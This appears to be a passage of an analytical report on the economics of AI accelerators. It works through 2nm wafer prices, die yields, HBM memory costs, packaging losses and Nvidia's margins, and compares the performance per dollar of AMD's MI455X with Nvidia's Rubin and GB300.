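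Competition could still force TSMC to cut its 2nm price. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung takes a scalpel to its 2nm wafer price tag* relayed a report that Samsung had reduced its 2nm wafer price to $20,000, a third below TSMC's. The discount only helps if enough of the dies work. With equal die sizes, a $20,000 wafer with a 40% yield gives the same cost per working die as a $30,000 wafer with a 60% yield. Intel's wafer prices have not leaked in the same way, but *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) suggested that Intel might raise its prices too instead of undercutting TSMC. TSMC's Wei argued that changing manufacturers takes about five years, from test chips to volume production. He has an interest in saying so, but long design cycles limit how quickly a cheaper rival can affect prices.

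### From wafer price to die cost

The standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies cut off by the wafer's round edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the terms are 88.4 and 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies. Omitting the edge correction would give 88 dies, more than a third too many. The formula leaves out the die's exact shape and the gaps between dies for sawing, so a real layout can differ by a few dies.

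The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects land at random:

yield = e^(−A × D)

In this formula, A is in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without defects than the formula predicts. Other models allow for this, but the difference is small at the yields considered here. A 60% yield on an 800 mm² die implies a defect density of 0.064 in this model and 0.067 in Murphy's, a common alternative. Spare circuits lower the effective density further.

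The last step combines the three numbers:

cost per good die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Epoch AI's cost model of Nvidia's B200 supplies inputs for a check. The B200 is a Blackwell accelerator with two dies of about 800 mm² each. In the model, a 4nm-class wafer costs $17,000 and holds 64 dies. At the most likely yield of 60%, an average of 38.4 dies work, so each good die costs $443 and the two in a B200 cost $885. Epoch AI allows for yields from 40% to 70%. The two dies cost $1,328 at the lowest yield and $759 at the highest.

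**Cost of two good 800 mm² dies**

| Wafer price | What the price represents | At 60% yield | At 40% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | 4nm-class, Epoch AI's estimate | $885 | $1,328 |
| $20,000 | 3nm, lower account | $1,042 | $1,563 |
| $27,000 | 2nm for Apple, or 3nm at the top of the higher account | $1,406 | $2,109 |
| $30,000 | 2nm, most common figure | $1,563 | $2,344 |
| $33,000 | 2nm in 2027, after a 10% rise | $1,719 | $2,578 |
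| $37,500 | 2nm in 2027, beyond the forecast | $1,953 | $2,930 |
| $45,000 | A16 or A14, highest rumour | $2,344 | $3,516 |

At a 60% yield, raising the wafer price from $20,000 to $30,000 adds $521 to the silicon cost of each accelerator. A whole GB300 costs about $42,000. If the yield also fell to 40%, the total increase would be $1,302. An error in the yield estimate can therefore change the silicon cost by more than the dispute over the wafer price does.

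A reported yield is of little use without the die size. According to TweakTown, early 2nm yields were in the mid-60% range. If a 65% yield came from a phone-sized die of 100 mm², an 800 mm² die would need eight such areas to be free of defects, so its yield would be 0.65 to the eighth power, or about 3%. If the 65% came from a very large die, the process would already be better than Epoch AI's central assumption for 4nm. Yields above 90% for SRAM, the memory built into logic chips, are just as hard to apply because SRAM test chips are usually small and have spare cells to replace faulty ones.

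### What smaller dies save

Small dies cost less per mm² under both the edge correction and the yield formula. The next table compares ways of dividing the same 1,600 mm² of silicon into different numbers of dies, at $30,000 a wafer and a defect density of 0.064.

**Cost of 1,600 mm² of working silicon at $30,000 a wafer**

| Design | Dies per wafer | Yield | Cost per good die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
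| 2 dies of 800 mm² | 64 | 60% | $781 | $1,563 |
| 4 dies of 400 mm² | 143 | 77% | $271 | $1,083 |
| 8 dies of 200 mm² | 306 | 88% | $111 | $891 |
| 16 dies of 100 mm² | 640 | 94% | $50 | $800 |

Going from two dies to eight saves $672, which is more than the $521 the higher wafer price adds. Four dies give 63% of the saving that sixteen would, and eight give 88%.

Splitting a design also adds costs, because each chiplet needs extra circuits to communicate with its neighbours and the package is harder to assemble. If those circuits added 10% to the area of each of the sixteen small dies, their total cost would rise from $800 to about $890, still far below the cost of two large dies.

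The cost advantage of small dies grows when a process is new and has more defects. Doubling the defect density cuts the yield of an 800 mm² die from 60% to 36%, but that of a 200 mm² die only from 88% to 77%. Two large dies would then cost $2,604 and eight small ones $1,012. AMD's MI455X, with its eight 2nm compute dies, is therefore much less exposed to early yield problems than a design with two dies at the reticle limit.

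### Whether transistors still get cheaper

For decades, each new node cost more per wafer but fitted so many more transistors on it that the cost of each one fell. One analysis that Sims mentions found no such fall for more than ten years. The move from 3nm to 2nm can test the latest step of that claim:

change in cost per transistor = (1 + wafer price rise) ÷ (density ratio) − 1

TSMC's stated density gains for N2P over N3E, and N2's gain for on-chip memory, give the following changes.

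**Change in cost per transistor from 3nm to 2nm**

| Wafer price rise | Logic (20% denser) | Whole chip (15% denser) | On-chip memory (11% denser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8% | −4% | −1% |
| 20% | 0% | +4% | +8% |
| 50% | +25% | +30% | +35% |

For a whole chip, the cost per transistor stays the same if the wafer price rises 15%, the middle of Investor.com's range. Transistors get slightly cheaper if the price rises 10% and much more expensive if it rises 50%. On-chip memory gains least from 2nm in every case, which is consistent with AMD's decision to leave the MI455X's cache on 3nm.

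The calculation assumes equal yields, but shrinking a large die improves its yield. An 800 mm² circuit on 3nm would occupy about 696 mm² on 2nm. At the same defect density, the wafer would hold 76 dies instead of 64, and 64% of them would work instead of 60%. The number of good dies per wafer would rise by 27%, so a 20% increase in wafer price would leave each one about 5% cheaper. But a defect density about a fifth higher on 2nm would reduce the gain in good dies to 15%, and new processes usually start with more defects. AI chip designers also tend to use extra density to add circuitry rather than to shrink the die.

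The outlook for the next nodes is worse if the $45,000 rumour is right. TSMC says A16 is up to 10% denser than N2P, and it said on its July call that A14 is close to 20% denser than N2. A rise in the wafer price from $30,000 to $45,000 would therefore increase the cost per transistor by at least 36% on A16, or by about 25% on A14. A more expensive transistor can still make computation cheaper if it switches faster or uses less power.

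### Spreading the design cost

A designer also pays to develop the chip before buying production wafers. The most common figure for 2nm is $725 million, but accounts of the same Taiwanese report disagree about what it covers. TechNode describes it as the cost of bringing the 2nm process to mass production, which seems far too low for a company with a capital budget of $60–64 billion in 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware describes it as the projected cost of developing a 2nm chip, but suspects it covers a whole family of chips. Apple, for example, had put nine products on 3nm. Spread evenly over nine products, $725 million would be about $81 million each.

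The cost per chip depends almost entirely on how many the designer sells.

**Design cost per accelerator**

| Total design cost | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3,000 | $300 |
| $725 million | $7,250 | $725 |

Spread over 100,000 chips, even the lower design cost is almost twice the $1,563 of 2nm silicon in a two-die accelerator, and the higher one is more than four times the silicon cost. Over a million chips, both are well below it. Epoch AI's cost model assumes shipments of 4.5–5 million Blackwell units, and at that volume a $725 million design would add about $150 per chip.

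Nvidia could therefore absorb the design cost easily, as could a cloud company that installs a million of its own chips. A start-up with orders for 100,000 would need a much larger advantage from 2nm to justify it. The start-up has to pay for a design on either node, so the relevant figure is the extra cost of designing the same product for 2nm instead of 3nm. If that were $200 million, for instance, it would add $2,000 per chip at 100,000 units, nearly four times the $521 added by the more expensive wafers.

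## From die cost to chip price: memory, packaging and margin

Logic dies make up about a seventh of what an AI accelerator costs to produce. Memory and packaging account for most of the rest, and the designer adds a margin that can be several times the total component cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the most detailed public breakdown, for a Blackwell accelerator made on a 4nm-class process.

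**Estimated component cost of an Nvidia B200**

| Component | Cost | Share of total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | Wafer price, dies per wafer and die yield |
| 192 GB of HBM | $2,900 | 45% | $14–17 per GB |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue |
| Packaging yield losses | $1,000 | 16% | Packaging yield of 65–95% |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% | Remainder |
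| Total | $6,400 | 100% | |

Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, draws a random value from each range and adds up the components. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals.

Packaging is the hardest item to estimate because TSMC doesn't publish a price for it. Epoch AI starts with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, attributes 70–85% of it to CoWoS and assigns Nvidia a share based on its 63–70% of CoWoS capacity. Capacity is measured in wafers, and Nvidia's large packages probably cost more per wafer than other customers' do, so Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's share by 1.0 to 1.3. It then divides the result by the number of Blackwell chips. The multiplier alone can change the estimated packaging cost by 30%.

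### What a failed package wastes

The manufacturer can't recover the dies and memory from a package that fails its test, because packaging bonds them together permanently. The working packages have to cover the loss:

cost of dies and memory per good package = (die cost + memory cost) ÷ packaging yield

The dies and memory in a B200 cost $3,800. At a packaging yield of 80%, their cost per good package rises to $4,750, a loss of $950. Epoch AI's range for this loss, $420 to $1,700, corresponds to yields of about 90% and 69%. This is the widest range of any component in the estimate. Blackwell's packaging yield was low early in production but has since improved.

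This loss excludes the circuit board and power parts because assemblers add them only after the package has passed its test. If a wafer of 64 dies costs $17,000, a defective die found before packaging wastes $266 of silicon, whereas a failed package wastes fourteen times as much.

Packaging losses also magnify every other price increase. At an 80% yield, an extra dollar spent on dies or memory adds $1.25 to the component cost.

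### Why memory's share is higher across the industry

Epoch AI has also estimated component costs for all the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, weighted by the number produced. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

**Shares of component spending on AI chips**

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Range for late 2025 |
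|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 60–67% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | 10–16% |
| Other | 15% | 10% | 8–10% |

Each range comes from varying one component's cost while holding the others at their central values. If all the costs were wrong at once, in the directions that shift memory's share the most, that share could be anywhere from 54% to 73%.

Memory's 63% is well above its 45% share of the B200's cost, partly because packaging losses are counted differently. The industry estimate has no separate line for them, so the wasted dies and memory are presumably counted under logic and memory. Dividing the B200's $1,000 loss between logic and memory in proportion to their cost raises memory's share to 57% and logic's to 18%.

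The rest comes mainly from newer chips with more memory. Nvidia's GB300, which took just over half of all spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, has 288 GB instead of the B200's 192 GB. At $15 per GB, its memory costs $4,320. Epoch AI assumes that its packaging costs 25–40% more than the B200's, or about $1,430. With the same logic dies, the same other parts and an 80% packaging yield, the total is about $8,460. Memory accounts for 64%, packaging 17%, logic 13% and other parts 6%, close to the industry shares.

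### Memory prices in 2026 and 2027

These calculations use $15 per GB for HBM3E, the memory in Blackwell chips. Nvidia's Rubin uses the next generation, HBM4. Early in 2026, Samsung was asking about $700 for a stack of HBM4, 20–30% more than for HBM3E, according to PC Gamer's *And I thought DDR5 prices were bad*. That is about $19 per GB for a 36 GB stack.

Prices for 2027 are much higher. TrendForce expects HBM4 to rise from $2.05 per gigabit ($16.40 per GB) in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per GB) in 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). People in the industry who spoke to the investment bank Cantor put SK Hynix's price at $32 per GB for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD, apparently for deliveries in 2027, according to 박's *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (2026).

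Samsung has proposed a price in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit, according to local media cited in The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). The investment bank Bernstein has the highest forecast, $53 per GB, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

**Reported HBM prices and the cost of 288 GB**

| Memory | Price per GB | Cost of 288 GB | Reported by |
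|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E in the B200 estimate | $14–17 | $4,000–4,900 | Epoch AI |
| HBM4, 2026 average | $16 | $4,700 | IT之家 |
| HBM4, 2027 forecast | $24–44 | $6,900–12,700 | IT之家 |
| HBM4, SK Hynix's price for Nvidia | $32 | $9,200 | 박 |
| HBM4, Samsung's asking price for 2027 | About $36–39 | $10,400–11,200 | The Tribune |
| HBM4, Bernstein's 2027 forecast | $53 | $15,300 | Zafar |

For Nvidia, $32 is a better central assumption than Bernstein's $53, which is still useful as a high case. The $32 figure comes from people in the memory business and is within TrendForce's range, while $53 is above it. TrendForce expects the average price of all HBM to rise 121% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). Applying that increase to the 2026 price of HBM4 would give about $36, although the average is also rising because buyers are moving to newer, more expensive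 memory.

HBM prices are rising later than ordinary memory prices because HBM suppliers negotiate annual contracts, while ordinary memory prices change every quarter. HBM therefore missed much of the general price surge that began in the second half of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (2026). The same factories can make either product, so memory makers can threaten to produce less HBM unless its price catches up.

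HBM also needs nearly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, based on TrendForce's forecast that it will take about 30% of memory wafers in 2027 but supply only about 13% of the bits. Its price therefore has to rise a long way for manufacturers to earn the same revenue per wafer as they do from ordinary memory. TrendForce expects no fall in ordinary memory prices before the end of 2027, so HBM is unlikely to become cheap before then either.

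Chip designers can reduce memory costs by fitting less memory. Several are considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve, which would cut a chip's memory from 288 GB to 192 GB. The cost would fall by less than the one-third cut in capacity because every stack needs a base die, whatever its height. TrendForce expects eight-layer stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabit. If the taller stacks cost $32 per GB, the memory bill would fall from about $9,200 to between $6,800 and $7,400. The chip would also be less suited to running large models.

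Memory is also making the rest of the data centre more expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. TrendForce expects total capital spending to grow by 50% that year, so it would imply that spending on everything else fell by about 9% during a construction boom.

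### A more expensive wafer compared with more expensive memory

Raising the wafer price from $20,000 to $30,000, the wider of the reported gaps between 3nm and 2nm, adds $521 to the silicon cost of an accelerator with two 800 mm² dies. On a chip with 288 GB of memory, a $1.81 per GB increase in the memory price adds the same amount. Forecasts of the HBM4 price in 2027 differ by more than ten times that increase per GB.

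The next table gives the full component cost for an accelerator of this kind, assuming a 60% die yield, an 80% packaging yield, $1,430 for packaging and $500 for other parts.

**Component cost of an accelerator with two large dies and 288 GB of HBM**

| HBM price per GB | $20,000 wafer | $30,000 wafer |
|---|---|---|
| $16.40 | $9,140 | $9,790 |
| $32 | $14,750 | $15,400 |
| $53 | $22,310 | $22,960 |

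After packaging losses, the more expensive wafer adds about $650 in every row. Raising the memory price from $16.40 to $32 adds about $5,600, and raising it to $53 adds about $13,200. Even a $45,000 wafer, the highest price rumoured for a later node, would add only about $980 more than a $30,000 one.

Comparing the cost of a 3nm chip from 2026 with that of a 2nm chip from 2027 can be misleading, because most of the increase could come from memory, whose price would have risen whichever node the chip used. To isolate the effect of 2nm, an analyst should use the same memory price for both chips.

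### The designer's margin

The chip's selling price follows from its component cost and the designer's gross margin:

price = component cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The B200 reportedly sells for $30,000–40,000. With a component cost of $6,400, that implies a gross margin of 79–84%, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. Nvidia's company-wide margin was lower, at 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Most of its Blackwell revenue comes from boards and larger systems, whose other parts probably have lower margins than the accelerator. The 80% margin is therefore suitable for pricing an accelerator alone but too high for a complete system.

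Nvidia spends only a small part of its gross margin on research and other overheads. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company forecast operating expenses of about $9 billion for the following quarter, on revenue of $108 billion. Nvidia could lower its prices considerably and still cover the cost of designing its chips.

Google and Amazon avoid most of this markup because they pay a manufacturing partner's smaller margin instead. Margins on individual custom chips are not public, so the example below assumes 50%.

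### Two rules for passing on a cost increase

When a component becomes more expensive, the designer can add the same number of dollars to the chip's price or raise the price enough to keep the same percentage margin:

- same dollars: price increase = cost increase
- same percentage margin: price increase = cost increase ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If the B200's logic became 50% more expensive, its dies would cost $450 more, or $563 more after packaging losses at an 80% yield. The table compares the B200 with a hypothetical custom chip that has the same components.

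**Effect of a 50% rise in logic cost on the price of a chip**

| | Nvidia-type chip, 80% margin | Custom chip, 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Component cost before the rise | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Price before the rise | $32,000 | $12,800 |
| Increase under the same-dollars rule | $563 (1.8%) | $563 (4.4%) |
| Increase under the same-percentage rule | $2,813 (8.8%) | $1,125 (8.8%) |

Under the same-percentage rule, both prices rise by 8.8% because the component cost does. The choice of rule changes the size of the increase by a factor of five for the Nvidia-type chip but only two for the custom chip. If both designers add the same dollar amount, the custom chip's buyer sees a larger percentage increase because the chip's original price includes less margin.

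When memory is more expensive, a given increase in wafer price raises the component cost by a smaller percentage. With memory at $32 per GB, moving from a $20,000 wafer to a $30,000 one raises the component cost by 4.4%, from $14,750 to $15,400. The chip's price would also rise by 4.4% under the same-percentage rule, but by only 1.2% under the same-dollars rule, assuming a margin of 72%.

### Which rule fits a market short of chips

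Economic theory supports each rule under different conditions. In a very competitive market, a cost increase that affects every seller raises the price by about the same number of dollars. A dominant seller with plenty of stock may instead keep its percentage margin if each 1% price rise always reduces its sales by the same percentage.

Neither condition holds in the AI chip market in 2026. Nvidia said in August that its customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth in the following fiscal year, but it had the supply for only about 70%. In November it raised the growth forecast to about 75%. When buyers want more chips than are available, the price depends mainly on what they will pay. Nvidia could therefore charge more even if its costs stayed the same, and it would have little need to lower its prices if wafers became cheaper.

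The rise in memory prices is a test of how Nvidia responds to higher costs. Its gross margin was 75% in the quarter that ended in July 2026. It expects 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then 72–73% in the following fiscal year, once price increases take effect. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief and now also interim chief executive, repeated this forecast in November. Prices lag behind costs because Nvidia is still filling older orders on their original terms, according to the German report *Nvidia Aktie*.

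Both rules can be tested against these margins. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25 to make, a margin of 75%. If the cost rises to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5%, in line with the forecast for January. Adding the extra $3.50 to the price raises the margin to 72.5%, the middle of the forecast for the next year. The same-dollars rule would therefore fit very well if memory prices stopped rising.

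Nvidia expects costs to rise further in 2027. If the cost of a $100 product rose from $25 to $35, adding the extra $10 to the price would cut the margin from 75% to 68%. Nvidia would have to charge $127 to reach a 72.5% margin and $140 to keep the full 75%. Its forecast implies that it will raise prices by more than its extra costs, but not by enough to restore its old margin. The forecast doesn't show exactly how much Nvidia will pass on, because the mix of products is also changing as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

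Bernstein's estimates for a rack of Rubin chips are closer to the same-dollars rule. Its price estimate is $1.3 million higher than an earlier one from Morgan Stanley, and its estimate for memory and storage is $1.2 million higher.

A forecast for Nvidia's chips can use the same-dollars rule as its low case and the same-percentage rule as its high case. For custom chips, the same-dollars rule is the more natural starting point because Google and Amazon are very large customers that know what the parts cost. A partner would find it hard to justify charging them $1,125 more when its costs rise by $563.

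### Whether competitors could push margins down

A lower margin would affect prices far more than the move to 2nm. An accelerator with a component cost of $15,400 sells for $55,000 at a 72% margin and $38,500 at a 60% margin, which is 30% less. The more expensive wafer adds about $2,300 to the price if the percentage margin stays the same.

Nvidia's largest customers have good reason to look for alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips, and OpenAI has claimed that its chip, Jalapeño, performs better than Blackwell. When an analyst raised this on the August call, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that many custom chips only run finished models, for a single cloud or service, while Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work in any cloud. He had an interest in saying so, but Amazon's purchases give his argument some support, since it designs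 its own Trainium chips yet is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Nvidia also sells to smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments, few of which could design a chip. Together with other industrial customers, they accounted for 44% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to October, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

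Nvidia's competitors also pay more for memory, if Cantor's figures are right. For 288 GB, AMD would pay about $2,300 more than Nvidia, and Broadcom about $1,150 more. AMD's extra memory cost is more than four times the $521 that the 2nm wafer adds to the cost of two large dies. AMD could still undercut Nvidia by accepting a lower margin, but it has less room to do so than chip prices alone suggest.

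Nvidia is also securing its supplies further in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. Rivals can force prices down only if they can deliver enough chips to customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and they need the same scarce memory to build those chips.

These conditions favour high margins through 2027. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least until its 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028, and its first 2nm-class accelerators are not due until the second half of 2028. By then supply may have caught up with demand, and Nvidia could find it harder to pass on the cost of its new wafers. If memory prices fell, its long-term contracts might also commit it to paying more than its competitors.

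## Comparing the first 2nm accelerator with 3nm and 4nm chips

AMD's MI455X is the first accelerator with 2nm silicon, so it is the first product that can be used to test these cost estimates. The natural comparisons are Nvidia's Rubin, reportedly a 3nm chip, and the GB300, from the 4nm-class Blackwell generation. At estimated prices, Rubin offers 2.7 times the GB300's peak 8-bit speed per dollar if only the chip is counted, but 1.8 times if the whole rack is. AMD's rack may offer even more speed per dollar. Wafer prices have very little effect on either result.

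### What is in the MI455X

AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026. Its eight N2 compute dies sit in two groups of four, with each group on top of a larger die that holds cache, memory controllers and the chip's internal network. Two more dies handle connections to the rest of the system. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* says these four supporting dies are made on N3P, the same version of 3nm that Rubin reportedly uses. Twelve stacks of HBM4 provide 432 GB of memory.

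AMD used N2 only for the compute dies because they do the arithmetic, so their speed and power use matter most. Cache would shrink little on N2. N2 wafers are also scarce, and AMD shares the early supply with Apple. The supporting dies still use a much newer process than their predecessors in the MI350 series, which used N6, a 7nm-class process.

ServeTheHome also credits N2 with reducing leakage, which matters in a chip that probably draws over 2 kilowatts. However, stacking the dies creates more joints that can fail during packaging. A failed MI455X package would waste about $7,100 of memory at the average HBM4 price for 2026, or $17,300 at the $40 per GB that SK Hynix reportedly charges AMD.

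### Shipments and reported prices

The MI455X is already in use. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November that volume shipments began in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their first Helios racks by then. *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) dates the first production shipments to September and forecasts that output will rise through the first half of 2027.

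Orders look large enough to make the design cost of a 2nm chip manageable. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes an agreement with Anthropic for up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X systems. A Helios rack draws up to 245 kilowatts, so 2 gigawatts would power about 8,000 racks, or nearly 590,000 accelerators, if none of the power went to cooling the building. A $725 million design cost spread over that many chips would add about $1,230 to the cost of each.

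The reported prices are for a whole Helios rack of 72 accelerators, and none comes from AMD or a customer. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse With MI455X* (Mujtaba, 2026) gave $5–5.5 million in July, and Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* attributed the same range to an unnamed industry estimate. Nine months earlier, TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree* (2025) had put the rack at $3 million. Memory prices rose steeply in between.

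### Peak speeds without sparsity

Chipmakers often advertise a second, higher peak speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Rubin's advertised 50 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits is a sparse figure, and its ordinary, or dense, speed is 35. Digital Citizen compared the sparse 50 with the MI455X's dense 40 and concluded that Rubin was faster at 4 bits, but the MI455X is 15% faster when both figures are dense.

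All speeds in the table are dense. The MI455X's figures come from AMD and Rubin's come from Nvidia. The transistor counts and the GB300's figures come from StorageReview.

**Specifications of the three accelerators**

| | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process for compute dies | N2 | N3P (reported) | 4nm-class (reported) |
| Transistors | 320 billion | 336 billion | 208 billion |
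| Memory | 432 GB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak speed at 16 bits | 5 petaFLOP/s | 4 petaFLOP/s | 2.5 petaFLOP/s |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 20.1 petaFLOP/s | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 5 petaFLOP/s |
| Peak speed at 4 bits | 40.3 petaFLOP/s | 35 petaFLOP/s | 15 petaFLOP/s |

The gain from the GB300 to Rubin is 1.6-fold at 16 bits, 3.5-fold at 8 bits and 2.3-fold at 4 bits. The 8-bit gain is the largest partly because the GB300 is relatively slow at 8 bits. It runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, whereas the other two chips run twice as fast at 4 bits.

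### What a rack costs

Morgan Stanley estimated that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would cost a large cloud company about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The comparable GB300 rack costs about $4 million. Bernstein later estimated the Rubin rack's cost at $9.1 million, according to Zafar.

**Estimated prices of AI racks**

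| Rack | Accelerators | Price | Price per accelerator | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 72 | About $4 million | $56,000 | Not named (Tom's Hardware) |
| Rubin | 72 | $6 million | $83,000 | Not named (Digital Citizen) |
| Rubin | 72 | $7.8 million | $108,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| Rubin | 72 | $9.1 million | $126,000 | Bernstein |
| AMD Helios | 72 | $5–5.5 million | $69,000–76,000 | Not named (Mujtaba, Digital Citizen) |
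| Rubin Ultra | 144 | $21 million | $146,000 | Not named (Digital Citizen) |

Digital Citizen's article on Helios also gives $3.5–4 million for a Rubin rack, which would make AMD's rack about 40% more expensive than Nvidia's. The Rubin price is hard to believe because Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge $55,000 per Rubin GPU, so the rack's 72 GPUs alone would cost $3.96 million.

Morgan Stanley attributes about $2 million of the $7.8 million to memory. The rack contains 54 TB of ordinary memory for its host processors, worth about $540,000 at $10 per GB, and at least $1 million of flash storage. Adding the HBM4 at its 2026 average price of $16.40 per GB brings the total to $1.9 million. The $2 million therefore seems to include the HBM, which is already part of the GPU's price.

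Rubin Ultra is a larger version of Rubin with 576 GB of HBM per GPU. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* estimates the HBM at $1.5 million per rack, or about $18.50 per GB. At the $32 per GB that SK Hynix reportedly charges Nvidia for HBM4, the memory would cost $2.7 million. Either figure is a small part of the $21 million that the rack could cost. The same article puts the ordinary Rubin rack at $6 million, so a Rubin Ultra rack would need to be 3.5 times as fast to match its performance per dollar. Since the Ultra rack has twice as many GPUs, each would have to be 75% faster than a Rubin GPU.

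### Performance per dollar by chip and by rack

The next table shows peak 8-bit speed per dollar, in gigaFLOP/s (billions of operations per second). The GB300's chip price is the $42,000 implied by Epoch AI's data, and Rubin's is Morgan Stanley's $55,000.

**Peak 8-bit speed per dollar**

| Accelerator | Chip price | Speed per chip dollar | Rack price | Speed per rack dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
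| GB300 | $42,000 | 119 | $4 million | 90 |
| Rubin | $55,000 | 318 | $7.8 million | 162 |
| MI455X | No reported price | Unknown | $5–5.5 million | 263–289 |

From the GB300 to Rubin, speed per dollar rises 2.7-fold for the chip and 1.8-fold for the rack. The rack gains less because its other parts have become much more expensive. Everything except the GPUs costs about $1 million of the GB300 rack's $4 million, compared with $3.8 million in the Rubin rack. These splits combine estimates from different analysts, but an error of a few thousand dollars per GPU would not eliminate this difference.

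Some of the extra cost is for better networking, cooling and power supplies, and some comes from the general surge in memory prices. By Morgan Stanley's figures, memory in the Rubin rack costs about $1.6 million more than in the GB300 rack. Without that increase, the Rubin rack would cost $6.2 million and the gain per rack dollar would be 2.3-fold.

Helios offers 63–79% more speed per dollar than a $7.8 million Rubin rack, or 25–38% more using the $6 million estimate for Rubin. AMD's reference design for Helios has 18 host processors and 18 TB of ordinary memory, compared with Rubin's 36 processors and 54 TB. A buyer who needs the extra memory would have to add its cost to AMD's price.

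AMD's MI455X chip is 15% faster than Rubin at 8 bits, so it offers more speed per dollar at any price below about $63,000. If accelerators made up 51% of the Helios rack's price, as they do for the Rubin rack, each MI455X would cost about $37,000.

A price of $37,000 might be hard to sustain. At $40 per GB, the MI455X's memory would cost $21,600, including losses from an 80% packaging yield. The N2 dies, packaging and other parts would bring the component cost to roughly $25,000, excluding the 3nm dies, and leave AMD a gross margin of about a third. At 2026 memory prices, the margin would be about two-thirds. AMD will therefore probably have to raise its price in 2027 or accept a much lower margin. In November, it also announced a cheaper alternative, the MI450X. According to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти*, this chip has the same computing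 speed as the MI455X but only 288 GB of memory, which would save $5,760 per chip at $40 per GB.

### How Rubin compares with the past trend

Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year is based on TPP. The GB300's TPP is highest at 4 bits, and Epoch AI's score for the chip matches its 4-bit speed, so a fair comparison with the trend should use the 4-bit gain. The choice of precision also matters to buyers.

**Rubin's performance per dollar relative to the GB300**

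| Precision | Speed | Per chip dollar | Per rack dollar, at $7.8 million | Per rack dollar, at $9.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 8 bits | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 bits | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The two chips went on sale about a year apart. Growth of 32–49% a year would multiply performance per dollar by about 1.3 to 1.5 over that time. The chip's 1.8-fold gain is above that range, while the rack's 1.2-fold gain is below it. At Bernstein's price, the rack's performance per dollar barely improves at 4 bits and falls at 16 bits.

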